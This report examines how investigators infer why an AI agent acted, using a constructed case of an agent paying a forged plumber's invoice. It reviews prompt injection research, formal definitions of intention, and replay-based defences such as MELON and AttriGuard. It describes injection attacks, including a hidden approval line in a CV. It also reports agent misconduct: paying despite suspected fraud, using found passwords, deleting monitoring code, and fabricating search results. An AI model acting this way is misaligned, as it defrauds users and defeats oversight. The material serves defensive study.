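# Inferring an AI Agent's Intent from What It Has Read, and the Limits of Doing So

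## What it means to ask why an agent acted

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading inputs and calling tools until a task is complete. People use agents to write software, sort email, book travel and pay bills. An agent acts partly on what its user asked for and partly on what it has read along the way, such as web pages, files and messages from strangers. When it does something odd or harmful, somebody has to work out why, because the remedy depends on the reason. Most of the evidence is the text available to the model at the time, and the reason is hard to infer because quite different reasons can leave the same record.

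### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, and other agents work in much the same way. A program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of the available tools, and the user's request. The model reads this and usually writes out some reasoning, its chain of thought. Then it produces either a final message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a single action with its arguments, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it produces a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again. One request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

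A model chooses its next step from its context: the request, the system instructions, the earlier steps and the tool results. Reconstructing a decision starts with that context, but parts of the record can be ambiguous or unreadable. Each item in a Codex prompt has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, in descending order: "system", "developer", "user" and "assistant". But Codex also files under "user" some text that the user never typed for this task, such as the name of the working folder and instructions gathered from several sources. The model's reasoning comes back as a summary plus an encrypted block. When a conversation outgrows the model's limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list that includes another encrypted item, so the model then works partly from content that a person can't read in the log.

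### One stream of text

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model receives the user's request, tool results and its own reasoning as one continuous stream, with only tags to mark where each role begins and ends. To test whether models go by the tags, they trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening in the open model gpt-oss-20b. The probes gave the passages of reasoning an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text, so the model was going by how the text sounded. This result comes from a single conversation, but Ye and colleagues found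 the same thing in other models when they put text that sounded like a user inside a tool result.

Prompt injection is text that someone plants in untrusted content to make an agent serve somebody other than its user. Untrusted content is text in the context that neither the user nor the operator wrote, such as a web page or a received email. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. SQL injection is an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it completely, because a database handles commands and data differently and they can enforce the difference. Prompt injection is possible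 because a language model has no such difference to enforce; it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem.

Models have nonetheless become much harder to fool. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* relayed Anthropic's figures for a model released in July 2026. No attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and on a more general test, attackers allowed 15 attempts had a 2.0% success rate. How far these results generalize depends on the test. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARGUS* that the usual benchmarks are too easy, because the user's request already spells out the action and the planted text is a crude order unrelated to the task. They built 320 cases in which the request left details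 open and the attack fitted its surroundings. Before they added their own defence, attacks succeeded in 28.8% of these cases.

### The plumber's invoice

Here is a constructed example of that kind. A user gives an agent access to an email account and a bank account, and writes "pay the plumber's invoice in my inbox". The agent searches the inbox and opens the invoice. It also finds a later email from the same address with new bank details for the firm. It pays the new account and tells the user that the job is done.

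The plumber may really have changed banks, or a fraudster may have got into the plumber's mailbox and written the second email. The log contains the same request, search, two messages and payment either way. The two cases differ only in who typed the email, and that was never in the agent's context.

The agent had to rely on its inbox. Weng and colleagues call tasks like this context-dependent. Their example is "pay my latest electricity bill", which requires reading the bill. They write the correct next action as *a* = π(*q*, *C*), where *q* is the request, *C* is everything read so far, and π is how the agent chooses an action from the two. An attacker adds a payload to one item in *C* and succeeds if the resulting action no longer does the same job as *a*. In the plumber's case, *q* specifies a payment and roughly who should receive it, but the account number comes entirely from *C*.

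Two obvious safeguards fail here. The first is to check that the agent's tool fits the user's request. Weng and colleagues show a defence of this type letting a fraudulent transfer through, because the user had asked for a payment and the agent was using the payment tool. The second is to have the agent treat everything it reads as data, never as grounds for action. An agent under that rule couldn't carry out a request like "do what Alice asked in her email". The forged plumber's email is also a little harder to guard against than the poisoned bill in *ARGUS*, which contains a hidden instruction to make an extra transfer. The plumber's email doesn't need to contain an instruction, because it can supply a false fact in the place where the agent was bound to look for a true one.

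### Four explanations of one payment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the harms that AI can do partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because that changes what one should do about them. Four explanations fit the payment to the new account.

The first possibility is that the agent acted in good faith on sound information. An agent acts in good faith when it is trying to do what it understands the user to want. Here, the plumber had changed banks, and the agent noticed and sent the money to the right account. Nothing needs fixing, and a safeguard that stopped this payment would have been a nuisance.

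The agent may instead have made a mistake, meaning that it took a harmful action without recognising the harm or the conflict with the user's wishes. Suppose the email is honest but says to use the new account for invoices from next month onwards, and the agent overlooked the date. The payment looks the same in the bank's records, but in this case a careful reader of the email could spot the error. Shah and colleagues recommend ordinary safety engineering for mistakes: testing, more capable models, automatic checks on actions before they take effect, gradual deployment, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes.

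If the email is a forgery, the payment is a manipulated action, meaning that planted content steered it through a command or a false fact. More careful reading might not have helped, so the response has to limit what a deceived agent can do. David C recommends fixed limits outside the model, and likes a rule from an online discussion that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. He also wants logs full enough to catch attackers while they are still practising, since they will probably need several attempts. For the invoice, a sensible limit would be a bank tool that blocks payments to any new payee until the user confirms it.

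Misalignment here means knowingly acting against what the user or developer wants. Suppose the agent recognised a sudden change of bank details as a common sign of fraud, knew the user would want to hear about it, and paid anyway to finish the task. To address misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose better oversight during training and, in case that fails, the sort of monitoring and access control a company would use against an untrustworthy insider. A wrong diagnosis can lead developers to choose a safeguard that won't work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a model that deletes the code meant to monitor it. A simple filter that holds destructive commands for the user's approval should be enough if the model was confused, but if the deletion was deliberate, the model will find a way round the filter.

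These categories overlap, as Shah and colleagues say theirs do. An agent that pays a forged account has acted in good faith, been manipulated, and made a mistake, since it did harm without realising. Calling the case manipulation is still useful because it attributes the bad intent to someone other than the agent or the user.

The line between mistake and misalignment is less clear, because it depends on what "knowing" means. Shah and colleagues use the word so broadly that it covers an "instinctive" bias a model picked up in training, and even a sincere belief, learned in training, that some harmful act is good. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists honest mistakes, prompt injection and misaligned models, but describes a misaligned model more narrowly, as one that pursues a goal of its own. It also lists overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal and is trying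 to help but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it happened to find. On the definitions used here, whether that is a mistake or misalignment depends on whether the agent knew that the user would object, which the action itself doesn't reveal.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* states the general problem as "behavior underdetermines motivation". In one of its ten examples, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after testers inserted defamatory material about Anthropic into the real ones. This looked like deception to protect the company, but investigation showed that the model had mistaken the material for a prompt injection, which its training had taught it to ignore. All ten examples turned out to have some kind of innocent explanation, which is a good reason not to infer motive from behaviour alone. It is a weaker reason to expect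 innocence next time, because the post collected the examples to show that such inferences can be wrong.

### Three questions inside "why"

Someone who asks "Why did the agent pay that account?" could mean at least three things. They may want to know what caused the payment, that is, which part of the context would have changed it if that part had been different. Assigning an action to the part of the context that caused it is called attribution. They may instead want to know what the agent was trying to achieve, or whether the user would have wanted the payment, given everything the user had in mind, including what the request left out.

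| What happened | What caused the payment to the new account | What the agent was trying to achieve | Would the user have wanted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email is honest | The email | Pay the plumber | Yes |
| The email is honest but applies from next month | The email, misread | Pay the plumber | No |
| The email is forged | The email | Pay the plumber | No |
| The agent suspects fraud and pays anyway | The email, and a tendency to finish tasks regardless | Close the task | No, the user would have wanted a warning |

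The honest and forged cases differ only in the last column, so we could not tell them apart even if we knew exactly what caused the agent's action and what it was aiming at. In the bottom row, the email might still turn out to be honest. The plumber would then get the money, the user would be content, and nobody would have reason to investigate the agent, even though it had knowingly gambled with the user's money.

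The question about aims is the hardest to make precise, because it isn't obvious that a language model has aims in the way a person does. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that one part of a model may drive an action while another part represents disapproval of it. The post treats a motivation as any simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations. Stricter, formal definitions of intention also exist, and they differ on how much one can establish from behaviour alone.

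### Who is asking

A filter has to infer why an agent is acting quickly, before the action runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users to approve commands and file changes by default, and they accepted 93% of the requests, often with little attention. Anthropic built a classifier, itself a language model, to decide in their place. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that this classifier-based mode had become the default on most paid plans. The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the tool results so that text planted in them never reaches it.

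The drawback is that the classifier cannot determine where a detail came from. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, chose the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The classifier is meant to block that, since the user may have meant a different job and this one may belong to somebody else. In the plumber example, the classifier would receive the request and a payment to some account number, but not the invoice or either set of bank details. It could not distinguish between an honest change of bank, a forged one and a number the model had invented. Under Anthropic's rule, anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user approves it, so the classifier would probably block all three.

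It is defensible for a filter to ignore why an agent acted. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action and says the right response is to block the action in every case. The software developer Simon Willison, writing on his weblog about the August change, distinguishes agents that do damage by accident from agents that follow instructions someone has smuggled in, and he worries more about the second. Blocking the action stops the damage for the moment in either case, but it doesn't show which problem needs fixing.

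That falls to an investigator, who comes afterwards with more time and possibly the whole context. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this work model forensics and says it must be neutral, as ready to clear the model as to build a case against it. An investigator can read the chain of thought, or run the agent again without the second email and see whether the money goes to the old account. This requires someone to have kept the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even then, a rerun may not match the original if the agent used live services that have since changed. Investigators of real incidents in 2026 have had to work within such limits. Reruns also can't establish who wrote the plumber's email, so the investigator has to ask the plumber.

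The remaining party is the user, the only one who knows what the request was supposed to mean. The user may remember the plumber mentioning a new bank, or may always telephone before paying a changed account, and neither fact is in the log. But the user usually lacks the agent's context. If the agent reports only that it has paid the invoice, the user has no reason to ask about the account number.

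## Formal definitions of intention and what behaviour alone can show

To decide whether an agent was trying to pay the plumber or only to close the task, we need to know what "trying" means for a program. The usual starting point is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which lets us describe a system as having beliefs and goals whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us predict what bears will do as the climate changes, and we can use it without looking inside a bear's head. Several researchers have tried to turn the idea into definitions exact enough to apply to software.

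### Intention as a reason for choosing

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention in terms of an agent's reasons for choosing one action over another. An agent intended to cause an outcome *o* with an action *a* if some other action *a′* would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause *o* too.

In their main example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the insurance money is worth 100 to Bob, losing the garage is worth −10, and he doesn't care about the car. Starting the fire is then worth 90 to him, and leaving the garage alone is worth 0. If the insurer were going to pay out anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100 and Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to collect the money. If Alice's car were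 going to burn anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0 and Bob would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

Lawyers call this direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome. They also recognise indirect intent, which covers side effects that were almost certain to follow from what the agent wanted. Bob has indirect intent towards the car. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent, which leaves a gap because misalignment, as defined in this report, depends on what the agent knew.

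The definition gives sensible results for failed actions and for means to an end. A robot surgeon operates on a patient who would certainly die otherwise, and the patient dies. The operation caused the death, but the surgeon did not intend it, because a guarantee of death without surgery would not make withholding surgery more attractive. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, work the machine and stop people from switching it off, because it would skip any of these steps if the result were going to happen anyway.

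Whether an agent intended an outcome also depends on its beliefs. In one example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him, loses control of the car from nerves, and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend this death, because he believed the pedestrian and his uncle were different people. Ward and colleagues therefore assess intention within the agent's subjective causal model, meaning its beliefs about the variables in a situation and how they affect one another. They prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in this model.

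### Several reasons, chance, and the choice of alternatives

The simple definition fails when an agent has several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. If any one benefit were guaranteed, she might still donate for the other two, so under the simple test she would intend none of them. Ward and colleagues look for a minimal set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good. Every outcome in that set is intentional. The charity's newsletter, which Alice also starts to receive, is not in the set because the alternative would be just as good without guaranteeing it.

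Chance needs similar treatment. A spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield, but some signals never arrive, and then the submarine picks a direction at random. If it happens to pick the minefield, the spy has got what he wanted without causing it. The final definition therefore also looks for a minimal set of circumstances in which the outcomes need guaranteeing. If π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), π̂ an alternative, *Y* the set of outcomes and *W* the set of circumstances, the main condition is:

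expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with *Y* fixed, in *W*, as π would have made it

No smaller *Y* or *W* may satisfy it.

Much of this comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which already used minimal sets. The paper first defines what it means to intend to affect a variable, such as whether a patient lives. An agent that intends to affect a variable intends to bring about a particular value of it if that value is possible under the agent's policy and no other possible value is better for the agent.

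Ward and colleagues found a counterexample to this last step. A recommender system shows addictive videos to increase viewing time. Its best result comes when the user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't influence whether that happens. Under the older definition, the system intends the user's viewing only when the user is asleep, not when its choice of videos causes the viewing. The newer definition gives the opposite answer in both cases.

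Both definitions leave the observer to choose which alternatives to compare. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally and funds a programme with five schools and four clinics over one with two schools and five clinics. He intends only to support the schools if the comparison is with the rival programme, but intends to support both schools and clinics if it is with doing nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second answer and suggest using a natural default as the comparison where there is one, but what someone intended still depends partly on the observer's choice.

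### Reading intention from behaviour

An observer seldom knows an agent's beliefs or utilities. Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version that needs neither: make an outcome certain, and see whether the agent changes what it does. If Γ(*M*) is the policy the agent adopts in environment *M*, the outcomes *Y* were intentional when

Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M* with *Y* fixed)

and, as before, the set must be minimal. They prove that this agrees with the subjective definition on two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it would adopt the best available policy under every possible change to its environment. It must also prefer its original policy to the alternative only when that policy is strictly better. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is close enough to robustly optimal, since it adapts to a wide range of prompts, but they concede that it is unclear how far the assumption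 holds for language models.

They first applied the test to agents that other researchers had trained on the video game CoinRun. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent had trained with coins in many places, and it did not run to the end when the coin was in front of it.

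Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call the emergency number and not self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended its first reply to get the user to seek medical help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, dropped the hints if the user had already said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple". When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first. The researchers judged only a handful of exchanges with a 2023 model, and did so by eye, so the tests illustrate the method but don't measure its accuracy.

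In one awkward result, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Making the user's knowledge certain changed GPT-4's behaviour, so on a naive reading it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named C-4, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along and given more weight to avoiding harm once the user named the explosive, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. The first explanation is close to mistake and the second to misalignment, and the change in behaviour fits both. The added sentence fixed the outcome but also gave the model information, which is hard to avoid because an experimenter can change a language model's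 situation only by changing what it reads.

### The invoice under this definition

The definition supports the earlier point that the agent has the same aim whether the email about the plumber's new account is genuine or forged. The agent intended to pay the plumber, because doing nothing would have suited it just as well if the plumber were certain to get the money anyway. This is also true if the email is forged, because the agent still believes that the account is the plumber's and so does not intend the fraudster's gain.

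The behavioural test could mislead even an investigator who knows about the fraud. If the investigator reran the agent with a note that the new account had already received the money, the agent would presumably not pay again, and the investigator might conclude that it had intended to enrich the fraudster. This would be a mistake, because the investigator would be describing the account as the fraudster's when the agent took it to be the plumber's.

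The test is more useful for an agent that suspects fraud but pays anyway to finish the job. If the task system marked the invoice as done before any payment, an agent that only wanted to close the task would stop, while one that wanted the plumber paid would still pay, or object. But the user's loss is still a side effect, like Alice's car, so direct intent doesn't capture what is wrong with the agent. The investigator also needs evidence of what the agent knew.

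### How goals and planning can trade places

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any agent. They divide the agent into a reward function *R*, which represents what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions. Its behaviour is then π = *p*(*R*). They assume that the observer knows π completely and can predict the agent in every situation. Even so, the observer can't work back to a unique *p* and *R*. Compare a perfect maximiser of *R* with a perfect minimiser of −*R*, each choosing an action *a* in situation *s*:

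- maximiser of *R*: chooses the *a* with the highest *R*(*s*, *a*)
- minimiser of −*R*: chooses the *a* with the lowest −*R*(*s*, *a*), which is the same *a*

No behaviour can ever distinguish the maximiser, which wants *R* and is perfectly competent, from the minimiser, which wants the exact opposite and always does the worst possible job of getting it. A third agent, which wants nothing and simply has the habit π, also behaves the same way.

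Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help an observer work out what an agent wants. Adding a couple of minus signs turns one description into its opposite, so the two are about equally simple. The agent with no wants has one of the shortest descriptions possible, whereas a realistic account of a person's goals and biases would be long. (They argue for this last point without proving it, and their measure of simplicity assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.) They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these. People often agree in their judgements of one another, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

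A payment agent's mistake can be hard to tell from misalignment, because different combinations of goals and competence can plausibly explain the same action. For example, the agent that paid the new account although the email said to use it only from next month may have wanted to follow the email but misread it, or it may have read it correctly but wanted only to finish the task. To choose between these explanations from the log, an investigator has to assume something about how well the model reads. The investigator could test how often the model overlooks dates when nothing is at stake, but that test assumes that the model is trying to answer correctly.

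### The same observations from two internal models

Bellot and colleagues assume the observer knows more. In their basic setting, the agent has an internal causal model of the world and picks the decision that scores highest under that model on a known utility, *Y*. The agent is also grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where people have watched it. The observer doesn't know what the model predicts for other environments. An agent is weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision because some other decision scores higher under every internal model that fits the observations.

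Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Each patient's blood pressure, *Z*, is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which the observer can't tell apart. In the table, 1 means a good outcome, and each pair gives the result of treatment 0, then treatment 1.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Results in the usual environment (both models) | Blood pressure fixed at 1: model A | Blood pressure fixed at 1: model B |
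|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

In the usual environment, the two models agree on every patient. Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so an AI with either model prefers treatment 1. Now suppose the AI has to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. Nobody has seen the other three types at that blood pressure, and the models differ on how those patients would respond. Under model A, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 0 scores 0.2, so the AI would stay with treatment 1. Under model B, they score 0.4 and 0.8, so it would switch to treatment 0. An observer cannot tell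 which the AI will do from watching it treat ordinary patients, however many it treats.

Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for ruling a decision out. In the simplest case, *Y* is either 0 or 1 and the agent sees nothing else about the patient before deciding. When the new environment fixes *Z* at *z*, the observer can rule out a decision *d′* if and only if, for some other decision *d*,

*P*(*Y*=1, *Z*=*z*; *d*) − [*P*(*Y*=1, *Z*=*z*; *d′*) + 1 − *P*(*Z*=*z*; *d′*)] > 0

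The first term is how often decision *d* went well in cases where *Z* was already *z*. The bracket contains the same quantity for *d′*, plus the share of cases where *Z* had some other value. The formula thus assumes that *d* would fail in every unobserved case and that *d′* would succeed in all of them. If the result is still positive, no internal model that fits the data could favour *d′*. For the medical AI, the formula gives 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4 for ruling out treatment 0 and 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8 for ruling out treatment 1. Both are negative, so the observer can rule out neither. The full theorem also covers information the agent sees first, which complicates the formula.

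A payment agent raises the same problem. Suppose there are a thousand logs of it paying suppliers who never changed banks. An agent that pays whatever account the latest email gives would have produced the same logs as one that pays only the account on file. The first change of bank details would distinguish them, as the second drug does in the earlier example.

The assumptions are generous, and relaxing them makes prediction harder. If the medical AI's model is only approximately right about its usual environment, the −0.4 in one worked case falls to −0.55. If the AI pursues its own notion of health that usually agrees with the official measure, the figure is −0.64. If the observer knows that blood pressure will work differently in the new environment but not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that no decision can be ruled out. They also show that observers can partly infer how much harm an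 agent believes its decisions cause. But any behaviour is compatible with an agent that considers itself perfectly fair, under a standard definition that compares a person's result with what it would have been had they belonged to another group.

### What interventions and internals add

These limits apply when an observer only watches an agent in the situations that happen to arise. An observer who can create new situations learns more. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds get tighter when the agent is grounded in several environments, each with different variables fixed, and the observer has data from all of them. Rerunning an agent with one input changed, the subject of the next section, applies this idea to real systems. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, however, because it holds even for an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

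In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, the open model that Ye and colleagues also studied, navigate grid mazes to a goal square. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, but its behaviour alone could also suggest that it had a second goal of collecting keys.

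They then trained probes to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, the maze as the model represented it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. Those moves look like mistakes by an agent with the right goal and an inaccurate picture of its surroundings. The moves alone could not support that diagnosis, and it is still tentative. With only four possible moves, and often more than one good one, some of the matches must be luck. The maps also fitted the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real maze did. Altering the internal activity at a single layer didn't change the model's choices; the researchers had to alter all the layers at once. The probes found information about the maze inside the model, but that does not establish that the model used it to choose its moves.

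### Guessing a goal from part of a path

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tested goal inference under favourable conditions. The study simulated pedestrians, each walking to one of 24 destinations. Each pedestrian had stable preferences, and some wrongly believed that certain places were closed. Because the researchers wrote the simulation, they knew every true goal and belief and could use them to train a neural network. The network had to identify a pedestrian's destination from some of that pedestrian's earlier walks and part of the current one.

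The network identified the right destination 36% of the time from half the path and 56% from the whole path. Random guessing would score about 4%, and guessing from the pedestrian's habits alone scored 12%. A rival method with built-in knowledge of how the pedestrians choose routes scored 93% on whole paths but only 35% at the halfway point. So the network's design explains much of its trouble with whole paths, but half a path leaves the destination uncertain even for an observer who knows how the pedestrians choose routes.

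False beliefs were much harder to detect. The network was right about 76% of its guesses as to which places a pedestrian thought were open or closed, but most places were open, so that figure overstates its ability. For closed places alone, its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 33%. Removing the part of the network that inferred beliefs barely affected its ability to predict destinations. An observer can therefore predict an agent's destination fairly well while being poor at detecting its false beliefs. This is discouraging for investigations of mistakes or manipulation, which often involve false beliefs. Real agents will probably also be harder to interpret, because Doering and colleagues gave their pedestrians explicit beliefs and desires, a fixed list of goals and a habit of taking nearly the shortest route.

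### Whether there is a definite goal to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goals objectively. Their main objection is that observations never settle exactly how specific a goal is. When a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now but not later, or an end to hunger, and one can always add further detail. Part of the goal may also lie outside the mouse. The mouse may be aware only of looking for something yellow, and the thing it finds is cheese because of how the world is.

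*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a related argument with simpler objects. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as wanting the room at 20°, and a rock as wanting to roll downhill. Dennett would reply that talk of goals is useless for predicting rocks. But usefulness depends on a standard the observer chooses, and the paper treats that choice as arbitrary.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether goals can be read from a model's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is evidence against a goal detector that works on any network, but it is weaker evidence against probes like those of Arghal and colleagues, which read the activity of a single model while it works on a known task.

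They follow Dennett in holding that several descriptions of an agent's goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, and that measuring goal-directedness shows how well the system fits the observer's framework. They accept that such measurements can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, but they would prefer to study how agents behave in realistic simulations.

An investigator can accept most of this and still compare descriptions of the agent's goal. "Pay the plumber", "pay the account in the latest email" and "close the task" all describe the same payment, but they lead to different predictions if the email is missing or the task is already marked as done. The investigator can test those cases and keep the description that predicts best, without deciding whether it was the agent's one true goal. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, such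 as whether the same agent would pay a plumber's new account without comment but query a landlord's.

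## Rerunning the agent with altered inputs

An investigator who wants to know whether the second email caused the payment to the plumber's new account can remove that email and rerun the agent, a method called counterfactual replay. The investigator restores the context as it stood just before the payment, changes one part of it, has the model generate its next tool call, and compares that call with the original. The program never executes the replayed call, so no money moves. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, lists three ways to change a part of the record: delete it, replace it or neutralise it. An investigator might use replay once, after an incident, but most of the research aims at filters that run it automatically while the agent is working, to catch prompt injections before they cause damage.

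### One payment in numbers

A model's choices are partly random, so a replay measures a change in probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of the agent paying the new account depends on its context like this:

| What the agent has in front of it | Chance that it pays the new account |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 |
| Everything except the user's request | 0.05 |
| Everything except the second email | 0.001 |
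| Neither the request nor the second email | 0 |

Removing the request leaves the agent with little reason to pay anybody, and lowers the chance that it pays the new account by 0.85. If the second email is removed instead, the agent pays the old account printed on the invoice, so the chance falls by 0.899. These drops add up to 1.749, far more than the 0.90 to be explained, because the payment needed both inputs and each test attributes the whole drop to the one removed.

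The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, fixes the double counting. It adds the inputs one at a time in every order and averages what each contributes. If the request comes first, it contributes 0.001 and the email then contributes 0.899. If the email comes first, it contributes 0.05 and the request then contributes 0.85. On average the request gets about 0.43 and the email about 0.47, which sum to 0.90. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Jaineet Shah (2026) applied the same rule to an agent's steps. In an artificial process that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, those steps received 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct equal split.

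These probabilities would be the same for an honest email and a forged one, and even a correct payment has to depend on what is in the inbox. So showing that an action depended on untrusted content cannot prove manipulation. Detecting manipulation by replay requires a more specific sign, and researchers have tried several.

### Replaying without the request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *MELON* that once a planted command takes over an agent, the agent's next step barely depends on the user's request. MELON therefore runs the agent a second time with the same tool results but a neutral prompt in place of the request. If a tool call in the original run closely resembles one from the second run, MELON reports an attack.

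Deleting the request did not work well, because the model, left with tool results and no task, sometimes treated the results as examples and made plausible but arbitrary calls. Zhu and colleagues instead used a prompt that normally needs no tools and added two worked examples of how to respond to it. An agent with no task of its own also turns to the planted one sooner, so the same call can occur at different times in the two runs. MELON therefore keeps a list of every call from the masked run and checks each call from the real run against the whole list.

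A variant that also added a defensive prompt was tested with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tasks with commands planted in the tool results. The variant let through 0.32% of attacks, and the agent completed 68.72% of its tasks. Three later defences, AttriGuard, CausalArmor and AgentSentry, were also tested on AgentDojo by their developers.

If the plumber's email contained an order to make an extra transfer, the masked agent might well make that transfer, and MELON would catch it. If the email instead contained a forged change of bank details, the masked agent would have no reason to pay, so MELON would classify the payment as dependent on the user's request and allow it. Allowing it would be correct if the change of details were genuine.

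### Weakening commands and keeping facts

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changes the tool results but not the user's request. It classifies a tool call as "intent-supported" if the user's task justifies it, given what has happened so far, and as "observation-driven" if the call needs more influence from untrusted content than the task warrants. A document can supply facts and details for a call, which counts as observation-driven only if the document also prompts the agent to make it.

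He and colleagues express that push as a difference of logarithms:

control effect of a call = log *p* − log *p*₀

Here *p* is the chance of the call in the real context, and *p*₀ is its chance in an ideal context where the tool results carry the same facts but have no power to steer. Nobody can build the ideal context exactly, and many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities. AttriGuard therefore approximates the comparison in four steps:

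1. It stops the proposed call before it runs.
2. A language model rewrites the tool results to weaken their commands. It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences, and changes "You should send the report" into "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also weakens stated reasons for acting.
3. The agent chooses again from the rewritten results. Its past actions stay exactly as they were, so that the two runs don't drift apart for unrelated reasons.
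4. AttriGuard checks whether the call survives. If the replay doesn't use the same tool, the call fails. If the tool and all the details match, it passes. If only the details differ, a judge model decides whether the call still fits the user's task.

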